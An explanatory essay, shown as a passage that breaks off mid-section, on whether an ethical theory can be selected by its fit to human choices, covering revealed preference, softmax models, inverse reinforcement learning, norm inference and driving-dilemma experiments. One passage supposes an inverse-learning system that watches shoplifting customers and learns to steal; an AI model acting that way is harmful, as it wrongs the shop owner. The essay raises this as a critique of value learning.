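# Selecting an ethical theory by how well it fits observed human behavior

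## What would it mean to choose an ethical theory by its fit to behavior?

An ethical theory is a general account of which acts are right and why. Choosing one by its fit to behavior means treating each theory as a model of what people do and preferring the one that best predicts their choices. Economists, psychologists and AI researchers already fit models to people's choices and infer values from them, and some of these models closely resemble well-known ethical theories.

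Suppose a driver's brakes have failed and the car will hit either one person in the left lane or three in the right. An experimenter presents this scenario, with varying numbers of people, to several thousand participants and records which way each of them steers. A modeler then finds that a short rule, "steer toward the smaller group", predicts most of the choices. Researchers have run large experiments of roughly this kind. What can we learn from the rule's success?

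If a theory that favors saving the most lives fits how participants steer, the modeler can use it to guess how they will steer in the next scene. Three further conclusions are that people care about saving as many lives as possible, that they hold a theory on which saving the most lives is always right, and that this theory is correct. A good fit supports some of these conclusions much less than others.

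### Descriptive and normative claims

A descriptive claim says how things are, and a normative claim says how they ought to be. "Most drivers steer toward the smaller group" is descriptive, and "a driver ought to steer toward the smaller group" is normative. "Most people believe that a driver ought to steer toward the smaller group" is also descriptive, though the word "ought" can make it look normative. A survey could refute it, and it could be true even if the belief is false.

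Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, an article on how researchers test the moral reasoning of AI systems, turn the distinction into two tasks. One is to predict what share of a population will give each answer to a moral question. The other is to derive an answer from the principles of a normative theory, with a valid justification. Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at the other. A system could match a town's opinions about lying exactly without producing a valid argument, and a system that reasons correctly from Kant's principles could still disagree with nearly everyone in the town. Neither task tests whether the normative theory is correct.

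### The theories

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its outcomes are. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, define the best act as the a in the set A of available acts that maximizes v(c_a), where c_a is everything that follows from a, and v assigns those consequences a value. The formula allows any choice of v. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives the deliberately absurd example of a theory on which an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. This theory is still consequentialist because only consequences determine whether an act is right. The driving model uses the number of survivors as its measure of good. It is a simple form of consequentialism, meaning one with few terms in that measure.

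Utilitarianism is the version of consequentialism that adds up everyone's well-being and counts each person equally, so it can conflict with the life-counting rule. Suppose the driver must hit either one child with seventy good years ahead or two people with a few weeks to live. The life-counting rule requires hitting the child, but a utilitarian, other things being equal, would spare the child. So behavior that fit the life-counting rule perfectly would not fit utilitarianism perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks classic utilitarianism into eleven claims, most pairs of which are logically independent. One is that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, and choices between hitting one pedestrian and hitting three cannot test that claim, however many are observed.

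Deontology is the family of theories that require or forbid some acts whatever their outcomes. Promises are the usual example. A classic utilitarian thinks breaking a promise is wrong because of the harm that follows. For many deontologists, having promised is itself a reason to keep the promise, even when breaking it would leave nobody worse off.

A constraint is a rule that forbids an act even when the act would bring about the better outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) illustrates this with a case philosophers call Transplant. Five patients are dying of organ failure, and a surgeon could save them all by killing one healthy patient and taking the organs. If the killing has no other effects, consequentialism favors it. A constraint against killing the innocent forbids it, and the most familiar versions forbid it even if it would prevent several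 other such killings. In Card and Smith's notation, a constraint removes acts from A before any values are compared.

Consequentialist and deontological theories disagree about Transplant but largely agree about the driving case. Many deontologists accept that a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one, because turning it redirects a threat that already exists. A driver who reasons the same way about the car can consider it permissible to steer toward the smaller group, and a consequentialist will steer there too. The life-counting rule predicts both drivers' choices, so its success does not show which kind of reasoning a driver used.

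### Four claims

People who fit models to choices, and people who read their results, often run four claims together:

1. The model predicts what people do.
2. The model describes what people value.
3. The model describes what people believe is right.
4. The model says what is right.

Each needs its own support. Prediction needs the least: the model must predict choices that the modeler did not use to fit it, and do so better than rival models. It does not have to resemble how the drivers think. Drivers who simply aim for the emptier-looking lane would usually hit the smaller group, so the rule would predict their choices well.

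To move from predicting people's behavior to identifying their values, a modeler needs an account of how values produce behavior, including how that process goes wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who prefers to drink what is in a glass, thinking it is beer, when it is in fact strong acid. Anyone who inferred values directly from the choice would conclude that this person wants acid. Even when nobody makes a mistake, choices alone do not identify a person's reward function, which is a rule that gives each state or act a number that the modeler assumes the person is trying to maximize. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that any observed behavior is optimal under a large set of reward functions.

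What people value can differ from what they believe is right. A parent might steer into three strangers to spare their child while believing that this is wrong. Kahane and Shackel (2010), in *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement*, a critique of brain-imaging research on moral dilemmas, add several reasons for caution. Many different sets of moral beliefs can lead to the same act when combined with suitable factual beliefs. Weakness of will and self-deception lead people to act against the morality they profess. Kahane and Shackel also doubt that most people without philosophical training believe anything general and consistent enough to count as a moral theory, and think it more likely that such people believe "a messy collection of fairly specific moral rules and considerations".

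If that last point is correct, the question of which ethical theory people hold may have no answer, and a model could fit their behavior closely without describing a theory that anyone believes.

People could be mistaken about what is right, so Gabriel concludes that studying what they do or already believe cannot by itself settle what they ought to do. The step from facts about people's choices to a claim about what they ought to do requires a normative premise, called a bridge premise, and philosophers have argued for centuries about whether any such step can succeed.

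A rule's failure to predict behavior also doesn't show that the rule is morally mistaken. If most participants had steered into the larger group, the life-counting rule would have failed as a prediction, but a consequentialist could consistently reply that they had chosen wrongly.

Some researchers report what people believe is right without claiming that those beliefs are correct. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), for example, describes Delphi, a system that learned from a large collection of moral judgments by crowdworkers. The paper presents the collection as representative of people's morality but expressly declines to endorse particular judgments as correct.

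*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) presents language models with a case in which someone witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, colleague, friend or relative. It asks separately whether reporting the crime is right, whether people report it, and whether the model itself would. These questions work just as well for people, and someone could sensibly answer yes to the first and no to the other two.

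### Three kinds of data

The evidence for any of the four claims comes from real choices, from hypothetical choices, or from judgments about cases.

A revealed preference is a ranking of options inferred from what a person chooses. These choices have real consequences, and include what people buy, how much they give away, and how they brake in an actual emergency. But many morally important situations almost never arise, so there are few records of, for example, drivers choosing which pedestrians to hit. Gabriel notes that revealed preferences are reliable only for choices that people encounter in real life, and gives emergencies as an example of what they miss.

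Experimenters can use hypothetical choices instead. They describe a scene, or stage it in a simulator, and ask what the participant would do. The driving case above is an example, since nobody gets hurt. Kahane and Shackel object that asking what someone would do elicits a prediction, not a moral verdict. In the footbridge version of the trolley case, the only way to save five people is to push a stranger into the trolley's path. A squeamish person might accurately predict that they could never push the stranger, while believing that pushing is the right thing to do.

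Judgments about cases are answers to questions such as "is it wrong?" or "is it acceptable?". *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas* separates them from hypothetical choices by asking participants either whether an act is acceptable or whether they would do it. The wording of the question also matters. Kahane and Shackel complain that many experiments asked whether an act was "appropriate". A yes suggests that the participant finds the act permissible, but it doesn't show whether they think it is required or think doing nothing would also be permissible. Utilitarianism normally requires the act that saves more people, so a participant who thinks either option is permissible can say yes without agreeing with utilitarians.

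The field's vocabulary makes it easy to confuse the answer a person gives with the theory they accept. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) explains that psychologists call an answer "utilitarian" when it favors the well-being of the larger number, and "deontological" when it conforms to a moral norm such as the one against killing. A participant can give a "utilitarian" answer without accepting utilitarianism or having heard of it.

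Moral philosophers mostly work with judgments about cases. W. D. Ross, a leading twentieth-century deontologist, called the moral convictions of thoughtful people "the data of ethics" and compared them to sense-perceptions in natural science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), Ross accepted that some convictions are illusory and should be rejected, but only when they conflict with others that stand up better to reflection, not to make a theory simpler.

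Philosophers standardly work with such data through reflective equilibrium, a method that John Rawls proposed and that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls dominant in moral and political philosophy. A person starts from considered judgments, looks for principles that would explain and extend them, and then revises each in light of the other until they agree. Someone who accepts "never lie" but judges that lying to save a life is fine has to give up one or the other. According to Knight's *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, philosophers accept the method's heavy reliance on opinion because moral principles do not follow from morally neutral facts, so their justification has to appeal to human judgment somewhere.

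Reflective equilibrium resembles model fitting, with a person's moral judgments as the data. But a modeler adjusts only the curve to fit the data, whereas in reflective equilibrium a person can also decide that an earlier judgment was wrong because it conflicts with a sufficiently appealing principle.

The method also uses only considered judgments, which come from people who know the relevant facts, are not frightened or upset, and do not stand to gain or lose by the answer. A driver with no brakes and two seconds to decide is in nearly the opposite position. Choices made in that state may be poor data for moral philosophy, even if they are excellent data about what people do under pressure.

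### Who wants the inference

Designers of machines have the most practical reason to choose an ethical theory by its fit to behavior. A machine that acts on human values needs those values in some usable form, and nobody knows how to write them all down. Inverse reinforcement learning seems to offer a way around this problem, because it uses people's observed behavior to infer a reward function that represents what they are after. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review of simulator experiments, argues that data on how people would actually act in tragic driving situations could help in designing algorithms for autonomous vehicles. Gabriel doubts that learning from behavior avoids the moral question, because somebody still has to decide whose behavior the machine learns from and whether to leave out people who are manifestly unethical.

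Economists who measure welfare by people's choices have a different motive, which is that purchases are easier to observe than well-being. If a person's well-being consists in getting what they prefer, their choices are evidence about it. Preference utilitarianism connects this evidence to moral conclusions by holding that the right act is the one that satisfies preferences most. But the theory combines two normative premises, that the good is the satisfaction of preferences and that people ought to maximize the good, and neither comes from observing purchases.

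Some philosophers, professional and amateur, want ethics to be tested against evidence, as physics is. In *ethics has evidence too*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, the opening post proposes that moral reactions to cases serve as evidence in ethics, as measurements of time and distance do in physics. One participant imagines a camp that would go further and build a theory from observed behavior alone. The reply is that many people feel they act unethically, so a record of what they did is not a record of what they think is right. Another participant quotes the writer Alonzo Fyfe, who objects to using moral reactions too. He argues that a researcher who scans people's brains while they think about stars is not doing astronomy. Someone in the discussion responds that astronomers can look at the stars themselves. If neither behavior nor moral reactions count as evidence about what is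 right, Fyfe needs to explain what does.

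## How are values inferred from choices?

Every method for inferring values from choices assumes something about how a person's values produce their choices, then reasons backward from the choices to the values. The oldest method, from economics, assumes that people always pick the best option they can afford. Later methods loosen that assumption, and some infer rules instead of values.

### Revealed preference

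In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of consumer demand on purchases alone, without appealing to feelings of satisfaction. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when another was affordable reveals a preference for the first. A later purchase can contradict that preference, for example if the shopper buys the second basket when the first is still affordable.

Suppose bread costs $1 and cheese $2 in the first week, and the prices swap in the second. A shopper with $10 a week buys 2 loaves and 4 cheeses the first week, then 4 loaves and 2 cheeses the second. Each week the other basket would have cost only $8, so the shopper revealed a preference for the first basket in the first week and for the second basket in the second. If more food is always better, no fixed ranking of baskets fits both purchases.

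The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such cycles of any length. Suppose a chain of purchases runs from basket A to basket Z, and the shopper could have afforded the next basket in the chain when buying each one. GARP requires that A cost at least as much as Z when the shopper bought Z.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved that this condition is enough. If a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, then some utility function, a rule giving each basket a number, makes every purchase the highest-scoring basket the shopper could afford, or ties it for highest. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, sets out how to build one. Let p_k be the prices at purchase k and x_k the basket. The modeler looks for numbers φ_k and positive numbers λ_k such that, for every pair of purchases k and s,

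φ_s − φ_k ≤ λ_k p_k·(x_s − x_k).

The utility of any basket x is then the smallest value of φ_k + λ_k p_k·(x − x_k) over all the purchases.

Suppose the shopper had instead bought 4 loaves and 3 cheeses, then 3 loaves and 4 cheeses. Each basket costs $10 in its own week and $11 in the other, so the purchases don't conflict. Setting every φ to 10 and every λ to 1 satisfies the inequalities. The utility of a basket is then the smaller of (loaves + 2 × cheeses) and (2 × loaves + cheeses). Both baskets score 10, and no basket the shopper could afford in either week scores higher. The shopper need not have calculated anything like this. Other utility functions also fit the purchases. For example, squaring these scores leaves the baskets in the same order.

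The theorem requires only that choices be consistent, so both generous and spiteful shoppers can pass the test. Krishnamurthy uses it to find out whether an adversary's radar adjusts its signals as if it were maximizing something. Even a shopper who refuses meat on principle can pass. Afriat's construction would give this shopper a utility that rises slightly with meat, because no finite set of purchases that passes the test can show that more of a good isn't better. The purchases fit a strict rule against meat as well as they fit a weak taste for it. Passing GARP therefore shows that someone's purchases fit some ranking of outcomes, but not that the person decides by ranking outcomes.

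### The softmax rule

A single cycle is enough to fail GARP, and people often choose differently when they face the same options twice. Modelers therefore usually replace strict maximization with the softmax rule, under which people choose higher-valued options more often, but not always. If V(a) is the value of option a, the probability of choosing it is

P(a) = exp(V(a)) / Σ exp(V(b)),

where the sum runs over all the options b, including a. With two options, only the difference d between their values matters, and the formula becomes 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). A difference of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), so the person picks the better option 73% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

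A modeler can also use the formula to infer values from choices, because the natural logarithm of P(a)/P(b) equals V(a) − V(b). In the case of the driver with failed brakes, for example, participants might spare the larger group 73% of the time when it has one more person. The natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is about 1, so one more survivor adds about 1 unit of value. If value rises in proportion to the number of survivors, participants should spare a group with two more people 88% of the time, and the modeler can test that prediction.

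Real experiments vary many things at once, so modelers use logistic regression. They might write the value of an option as

V = w₁ × (number of survivors) + w₂ × (1 if the car swerves, 0 if not),

and have a computer search for the weights that give the recorded choices the highest probability. If w₁ comes out at 1 and w₂ at −0.5, participants choose, on average, as if avoiding a swerve were worth half a life. The size of the weights also depends on how noisy the choices are. Someone who answers more randomly gets smaller weights throughout, but the ratio between them can stay the same. And a feature that the modeler leaves out gets no weight, however much participants care about it.

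Economists and AI researchers justify the softmax rule differently. In the economists' account, each option has a further value that the modeler can't see and treats as random, and the person picks the option with the highest total. In the AI researchers' account, the person maximizes value plus a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly they spread their choices over the options. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two accounts predict the same behavior when the modeler matches their scales. On the economists' account, the 27% who spare the smaller group may have had good reasons that the modeler didn't record, and their choices alone can't show whether they made a mistake.

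People seem to reason backward from choices in much the same way. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, showed participants 47 choices and asked them to rank how strongly each one suggested that someone liked a particular item. Their model inverts the softmax rule using Bayes's rule, so the probability of a set of preferences, given a choice, is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of that choice under those preferences. Someone who takes one candy and gives up four others probably likes it a lot, but someone who takes four candies instead of one reveals little about any of the four, because almost anyone would do the same. The participants' rankings agreed with the model's. This agreement is evidence about how people interpret choices, but their interpretations could still be wrong.

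### Inverse reinforcement learning

Many choices matter mainly because of where they lead. A driver turns left to reach a road that leads to another road that leads to work. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a method for inferring rewards from such sequences of choices. The modeler describes the possible states, such as being at a certain intersection, the acts available in each state, and the probability that each act leads to each next state. The modeler adds up the rewards along a sequence, using a discount factor to give later rewards less weight. A policy specifies how likely the person is to take each act in each state. Ordinary reinforcement learning is used to find the policy that earns the most under a given reward function, while IRL is used to infer the reward function from a policy or a sample of someone's behavior.

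Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, asked which reward functions make an observed policy optimal. For the policy to be optimal, following it must, in every state, earn at least as much as departing from it. Each possible departure gives an inequality, and the solutions are the reward functions that satisfy every inequality.

A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behavior, because every policy is optimal under it. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that no single experiment can rule out a constant reward. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible. This excludes the zero reward, but it is a heuristic, since nothing about people implies that they prefer what they do as strongly as the data allow.

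The difficulty goes beyond the zero reward. Suppose a driver can get to work in 10 minutes on the highway or in 8 on a side street that passes a school. The driver takes the highway on 95 days out of 100. A modeler tries two reward functions that both subtract 1 per minute. One also subtracts 5 for passing the school, while the other adds 5 for using the highway.

| Route | Minutes | Reward with school penalty | Reward with highway bonus |
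|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 10 | −10 | −5 |
| Side street past the school | 8 | −13 | −8 |
| New back road, no school | 8 | −8 | −8 |

Before the back road opens, the highway scores 3 higher than the other route under both functions, so the softmax rule predicts under either one that the driver will take the highway 95% of the time. The function with the school penalty describes a driver who avoids endangering children, and the one with the highway bonus describes a driver who enjoys highways. Opening the back road would distinguish the two functions, which more trips on the same two routes can't do, because the school penalty predicts that the driver will usually switch to the back road and the highway bonus predicts that the driver will usually stay on the highway.

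The softmax rule at least rules out the zero reward here, since zero would predict an even split between the routes. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) built a method around this rule in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They describe each route by its features, such as miles of highway and number of left turns, and define its reward as a weighted sum of those features. They look for a probability distribution over routes whose average features match those of the observed trips. Many distributions match, so they choose the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preference that the matching doesn't require. In that distribution, a route's probability is proportional to exp(reward).

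They tested the method on 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, whose GPS records covered more than 100,000 miles. The fitted model described routes with 22 feature counts. On 7,403 trips not used for fitting, its most probable route covered at least 90% of the driver's actual route in 53% of cases, compared with 43% for a model that predicted the fastest route. Travel time alone therefore gave most of the fitted model's accuracy, and the fitted model still fell short of the 90% threshold on nearly half the trips.

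Maximum entropy doesn't settle the choice between the school penalty and the highway bonus, because both give the same probabilities. Kang presents a theorem, due to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, that describes exactly how much ambiguity remains. With the transition probabilities and discount factor β fixed, two reward functions produce the same softmax policy if and only if they differ by

Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s′)],

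where s is the current state, s′ is the next one, E is the expected value, and Φ is any bounded function of the state. Apart from discounting, this is like giving the driver 5 points at the highway entrance and taking them back at the exit. The driver's total doesn't change, so neither do the driver's choices.

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one act in each state. If the modeler stipulates that the highway is worth −10, the school penalty follows, but only because of the stipulation. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead favors rewards with a simple structure, such as few nonzero entries. Simplicity doesn't always remove the ambiguity, because the school penalty and the highway bonus each require one term besides the penalty for time.

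Bayesian IRL keeps all the candidates and gives each a probability, as *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains in its survey of IRL methods. This makes the ambiguity explicit but doesn't remove it. If the modeler initially considers the school penalty three times as probable as the highway bonus, the odds will still be exactly three to one after a thousand more trips on the two original routes.

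Even the right reward function can omit why a person values an outcome. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, imagines Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. An IRL system that observes her might infer that being vaccinated is rewarding in itself. A utility function can rank both being vaccinated and avoiding the flu highly, but it can't represent that she values the first because of the second. Someone trying to tell which ethical theory a person holds would often need that information.

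### Inferring constraints and norms

A modeler can also supply the reward and infer the constraints that a person obeys while pursuing it. This is called inverse constraint learning or inverse constrained reinforcement learning. The evidence for these constraints is the reward that the person passed up. As *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) explains, the inferred constraints forbid highly rewarding behavior that the person chose to avoid.

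In the driver example, if the modeler supplies only a reward of −1 per minute, the driver keeps passing up a faster route, so the method infers that the street past the school is off limits. The modeler then has to treat the five trips along it as lapses. The same record yielded a penalty or a bonus earlier, and it yields a prohibition here only because the modeler started from a different assumption.

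Constraints are also ambiguous, because one that forbids everything the driver never did would fit perfectly. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes the usual answer, which is to find the smallest set of constraints that makes the demonstrations most probable. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) explains how the search can work. A simulated agent maximizes the known reward, and the modeler finds the constraint that best separates the states the agent visits from those the demonstrator visits. The agent then maximizes the reward again under that constraint.

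The inferred constraint may still differ from the one the demonstrator had in mind. In an example from *Your Learned Constraint*, a demonstrator avoids hitting a tree. The method infers the larger region from which a collision is unavoidable, rather than the tree's location. A driver whose only rule is "don't hit the tree" would therefore appear to have a rule against speeding toward it.

Norm inference looks for rules that can apply to whole sequences of events. In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) write candidate rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always", "next", "eventually" and "until". They score each rule on fit and brevity. To measure fit, they count the moments one would have to delete from the record for the demonstrator to have kept the rule, giving later moments less weight,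 and then subtract the same weighted count for random behavior. A rule therefore fits well if the demonstrator mostly keeps it and someone acting randomly wouldn't. They measure brevity by the number of symbols in the rule. They don't combine the two scores, but keep every rule that no other rule beats on both.

Attempts can be much better evidence than results for inferring norms. In one test, the demonstrator was trying to keep the world in a good state, but each attempt had only a 1% chance of success. When the method used only the outcomes, it found the right rule in 2 of 20 runs, and in most runs it returned a rule that nothing could ever satisfy. When it used the demonstrator's actions, it found the right rule in all 20 runs.

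The other test, which bears more directly on ethical theories, used a simulated cleaning robot that followed the rule "keep vacuuming until the room is clean", breaking off to recharge. The method never returned that rule as one of its best, but in every run it returned "the room is always clean" and "the room is always eventually clean". The second was shorter than the true rule and a better fit. Kasenberg and Scheutz reasonably suggest that the shorter rules describe the behavior better. But the method replaced the robot's instruction about what to do with a goal about how things turn out. The test shows that a simple description based on outcomes can fit an agent's behavior well even when the agent was following a rule about acts. It was a toy problem with three identical demonstrations of ten steps each, so it doesn't show how often this would happen with people.

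Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, found a case in which inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does badly. A care robot should help a patient if and only if the patient's most recent signal gave consent. The patient signals only occasionally, and the description of the current state doesn't include earlier signals, so between signals the robot can't tell from the state whether it should help. As a result, a standard IRL algorithm that had watched a demonstrator follow the norm did the wrong thing in 30% to 70% of time steps in each of 500 trials.

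Kasenberg and colleagues accept that adding the patient's latest wish to the state would work here, but argue that designers can't know which parts of the past matter until they know the norm. Norm inference adds the memory that each candidate rule needs, though designers must still supply the basic vocabulary, including a term for consent. The experiment is therefore evidence against IRL with a poor description of the state. It doesn't settle whether some reward function on a richer description could capture the norm.

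These methods make different assumptions about the demonstrator. Standard IRL assumes someone who approximately maximizes a reward that depends on the current state and act. Constraint learning assumes someone who maximizes a reward the modeler already knows while staying within limits. Norm inference assumes someone trying to follow a rule that the given vocabulary can express. None of them assumes the demonstrator is good. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, describe a shop with a $30 trinket that is worth $60 to the customer, and a penalty of 100 for anyone caught stealing it. Stealing has a higher expected value than buying if the chance of being caught is below about 30%, and an IRL system that learns from customers who steal will learn to steal.

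Kasenberg and Scheutz suggested that, besides watching, a learner could pose new situations and ask the demonstrator to act in them. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) pursues a related idea, in which the learner chooses questions that distinguish between the remaining candidate rules. The new back road likewise distinguishes between the driver's two reward functions.

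### Learning several values and their weights

Recent work also tries to learn several values at once. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a list of named values and infer two things. The first is what each value means in practice, which they represent as a separate reward function for each value. The second is how much weight each person gives to each value. For a person i and n values, the total reward is

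R_i = w_i1 R_1 + w_i2 R_2 + … + w_in R_n.

Two drivers can agree about which roads are safe and which are fast, and still take different routes because one gives safety more weight. A single reward function fitted to both drivers would hide that difference in priorities.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn from demonstrations and from comparisons between pairs of trajectories. They tested the approach on simulated firefighters and on route choices in a road network based on Shanghai's. Correlations between the values made the weights harder to learn in the road network. For example, if the fastest roads were always the cheapest, route choices could not show whether a driver cared about time or money.

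The modelers state that their model takes a consequentialist view of values, and they report that consequentialism is by far the most common choice in work of this kind. Each person in the model weighs rewards and pursues the highest total. The modelers assumed in advance that people choose this way, and used the data to determine the weights.

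## Do models fitted to life-and-death driving choices favor simple consequentialism?

Driving dilemmas provide some of the best evidence for interpreting fitted models as consequentialist. Most people steer toward the smaller group, and simple models that assign a value to each possible victim predict most choices. But the main studies never fitted a serious deontological model to the same choices, and the models that predict well give some people more weight than others, contrary to utilitarianism.

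### One value for each obstacle

In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) had 105 people drive a virtual car on a suburban road. Two obstacles came out of the fog, one in each lane, and participants, who couldn't brake, chose a lane with the arrow keys. The 17 obstacles included objects, animals, people and groups. In some trials one lane was empty, which let the researchers count how often people hit something by mistake. Each participant drove nine slow trials, with four seconds to choose, and nine fast ones, with one second.

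The researchers excluded four participants, which left 909 trials at each speed. One had partly misunderstood the task. The other three had chosen against the model's predictions more than half the time, so dropping them made the fit look slightly better than it was.

The researchers pooled everyone's trials and fitted three logistic regressions. Each model calculates a number X for every trial, and the higher X is, the more likely the driver is to choose the left lane. The models differ in how they calculate X. In the pairing model, each of the 153 possible pairs has its own number, which counts for or against the left lane depending on which of the two obstacles is in that lane. In the obstacle model, each obstacle has one number, which the researchers call its value of life, and X is the value of the obstacle on the right minus the value of the one on the left. The cluster model uses the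 same subtraction but has only five values, one each for an empty lane, objects, animals, humans, and groups. All three models also include terms for the car's starting lane and for any general preference for left or right.

The obstacle model gave a boy a value of 2.76 and a man 2.12. From the difference of 0.64, it predicts that participants will spare the boy over the man 65.5% of the time. The model places every obstacle on one scale, so it can't represent cycles like the one in the fitted pairing model, which ranked the goat above the boar, the boar above the deer, and the deer above the goat.

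The researchers measured accuracy on trials that they had held back from the fitting:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy with 4 seconds | Accuracy with 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing | 155 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Obstacle | 20 | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| Cluster | 7 | 91.2% | 80.5% |

Sütfeld and colleagues concluded that a single scale of value adequately captures decisions of this kind. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The pairing model had only about six trials per pair at each speed, so it fitted a lot of noise. In the slow trials, for example, the man and the woman appeared together only five times, and participants hit the man in four of them, even though the obstacle model gives him a slightly higher value. The pairing model can describe any pattern that the obstacle model can, so with enough data it should do at least as well. Its worse performance here shows that 909 trials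 are too few to reveal departures from a single scale, if there are any. Sütfeld and colleagues accept that they can't rule out more complex effects.

The cluster model did about as well as the obstacle model, and it beat both rivals under a standard penalty for extra parameters. But it assigns a child and an adult the same value, so most of its success comes from ranking people above animals and animals above objects. That ranking is consistent with most moral theories, including strict Kantianism.

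Time pressure made the choices noisier. When one lane was empty, participants hit the only obstacle in 2.8% of slow trials and 12.0% of fast ones. The fitted values also covered only half as wide a range in the fast trials. Random errors alone could have caused this narrowing, so participants may have cared about the same things at both speeds but pressed the wrong key more often in the fast trials. The researchers couldn't tell whether errors explained the whole difference.

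In the slow trials, participants also tended to stay in the lane where they started. The fitted weight was 0.47, so a driver facing two equally valued obstacles would stay in lane about 62% of the time. The starting lane is the only term in these models that resembles a rule about acts. Adding it to a model with only the five category values raised accuracy from 86.4% to 91.2%, mainly by improving predictions of choices within a category, such as between two people. As the researchers point out, staying in lane and hitting the more valuable obstacle could be a deontological choice not to intervene. It could also be inertia. The tendency disappeared in the fast trials, which is odd if drivers were just too slow to react.

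### One person or several

Most of those trials provide little evidence about how the number of lives affects choices. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, varied the numbers. They used a similar simulator, gave 189 participants four seconds per choice, and put one adult in one lane and two, four or six in the other.

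| People in the two lanes | Participants who hit the larger group |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 7 of 189 |
| 1 and 4 | 12 of 189 |
| 1 and 6 | 7 of 189 |

These results also count against a rule of never swerving. The starting lane was random, so anyone following that rule would have hit the larger group, of four people, about half the time. Even if all 12 participants who hit that group were following the rule, only about 12 more would have followed it and spared the group by chance. At most, then, roughly one participant in eight followed the rule.

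When the two lanes held one person each, participants tended to spare the younger one. To test whether participants were reacting to height, the researchers added a kneeling adult as tall as the child. Participants still spared the child. They also spared the kneeling adult more often than a standing one, so posture had some effect. Counting lives can't explain any of these choices, because one person dies either way. Faulhaber and colleagues suggest that participants may have been minimizing the loss of healthy years.

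Another set of trials tested whether participants would break a traffic rule to hit fewer people. Participants began on a street with two to seven adults ahead, and could avoid them by driving onto a sidewalk where one adult stood. German law forbids driving on the sidewalk, and the researchers expected drivers to have absorbed the rule. Most drove onto the sidewalk anyway, whatever the size of the group.

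The researchers then looked for a switch point by fitting curves in which the share of drivers taking the sidewalk rises steadily with the size of the group and then levels off. The best curve leveled off between two and three people. In the self-sacrifice trials, where the alternative to hitting a group was driving into a chasm, it leveled off between four and five. These figures mark where adding more people to the group stopped making much difference, not where most people changed their minds. About half the participants consistently chose the chasm, however few people it would save.

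Individual participants were consistent as well. Changing only 2.6% of the sidewalk choices and 5.2% of the self-sacrifice choices would make every participant fit a personal threshold exactly. Faulhaber and colleagues describe the overall pattern as utilitarian. But someone who drives onto the sidewalk to save five people and not to save two is behaving like a moderate deontologist, who thinks a rule may be broken once enough lives are at stake, rather than simply counting lives.

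Some participants said afterward that the car, which was going 36 km/h, was too slow to kill anyone it hit. Someone who believed this would expect driving into the group to injure several people and driving into the chasm to kill the driver. A driver who hit the group could therefore have been trying to minimize deaths, even though the recorded choice looks like self-preservation.

The experiment also lost some of the people most likely to object to it. Of the 216 participants, 15 didn't finish, either because of nausea or because they disagreed with the setup, and some left because they were uncomfortable hitting the virtual pedestrians. Participants had only two arrow keys, so a person who believes that nobody may choose whom to kill could express this only by quitting.

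### The Moral Machine

The largest collection of driving dilemmas comes from *The Moral Machine Experiment*, in which Awad, Dsouza and colleagues showed website visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and asked them, "What should the self-driving car do?" They collected 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The visitors were judging what a machine should do, so their answers aren't evidence of how they themselves would drive.

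Each outcome killed between one and five characters, who came in 20 types, such as a girl, a male doctor, a criminal and a cat. A session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other 12 included two for each of six comparisons: humans or pets, more characters or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit people or large ones, and people of higher or lower status. The site also varied whether sparing a group required the car to swerve, whether one group was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

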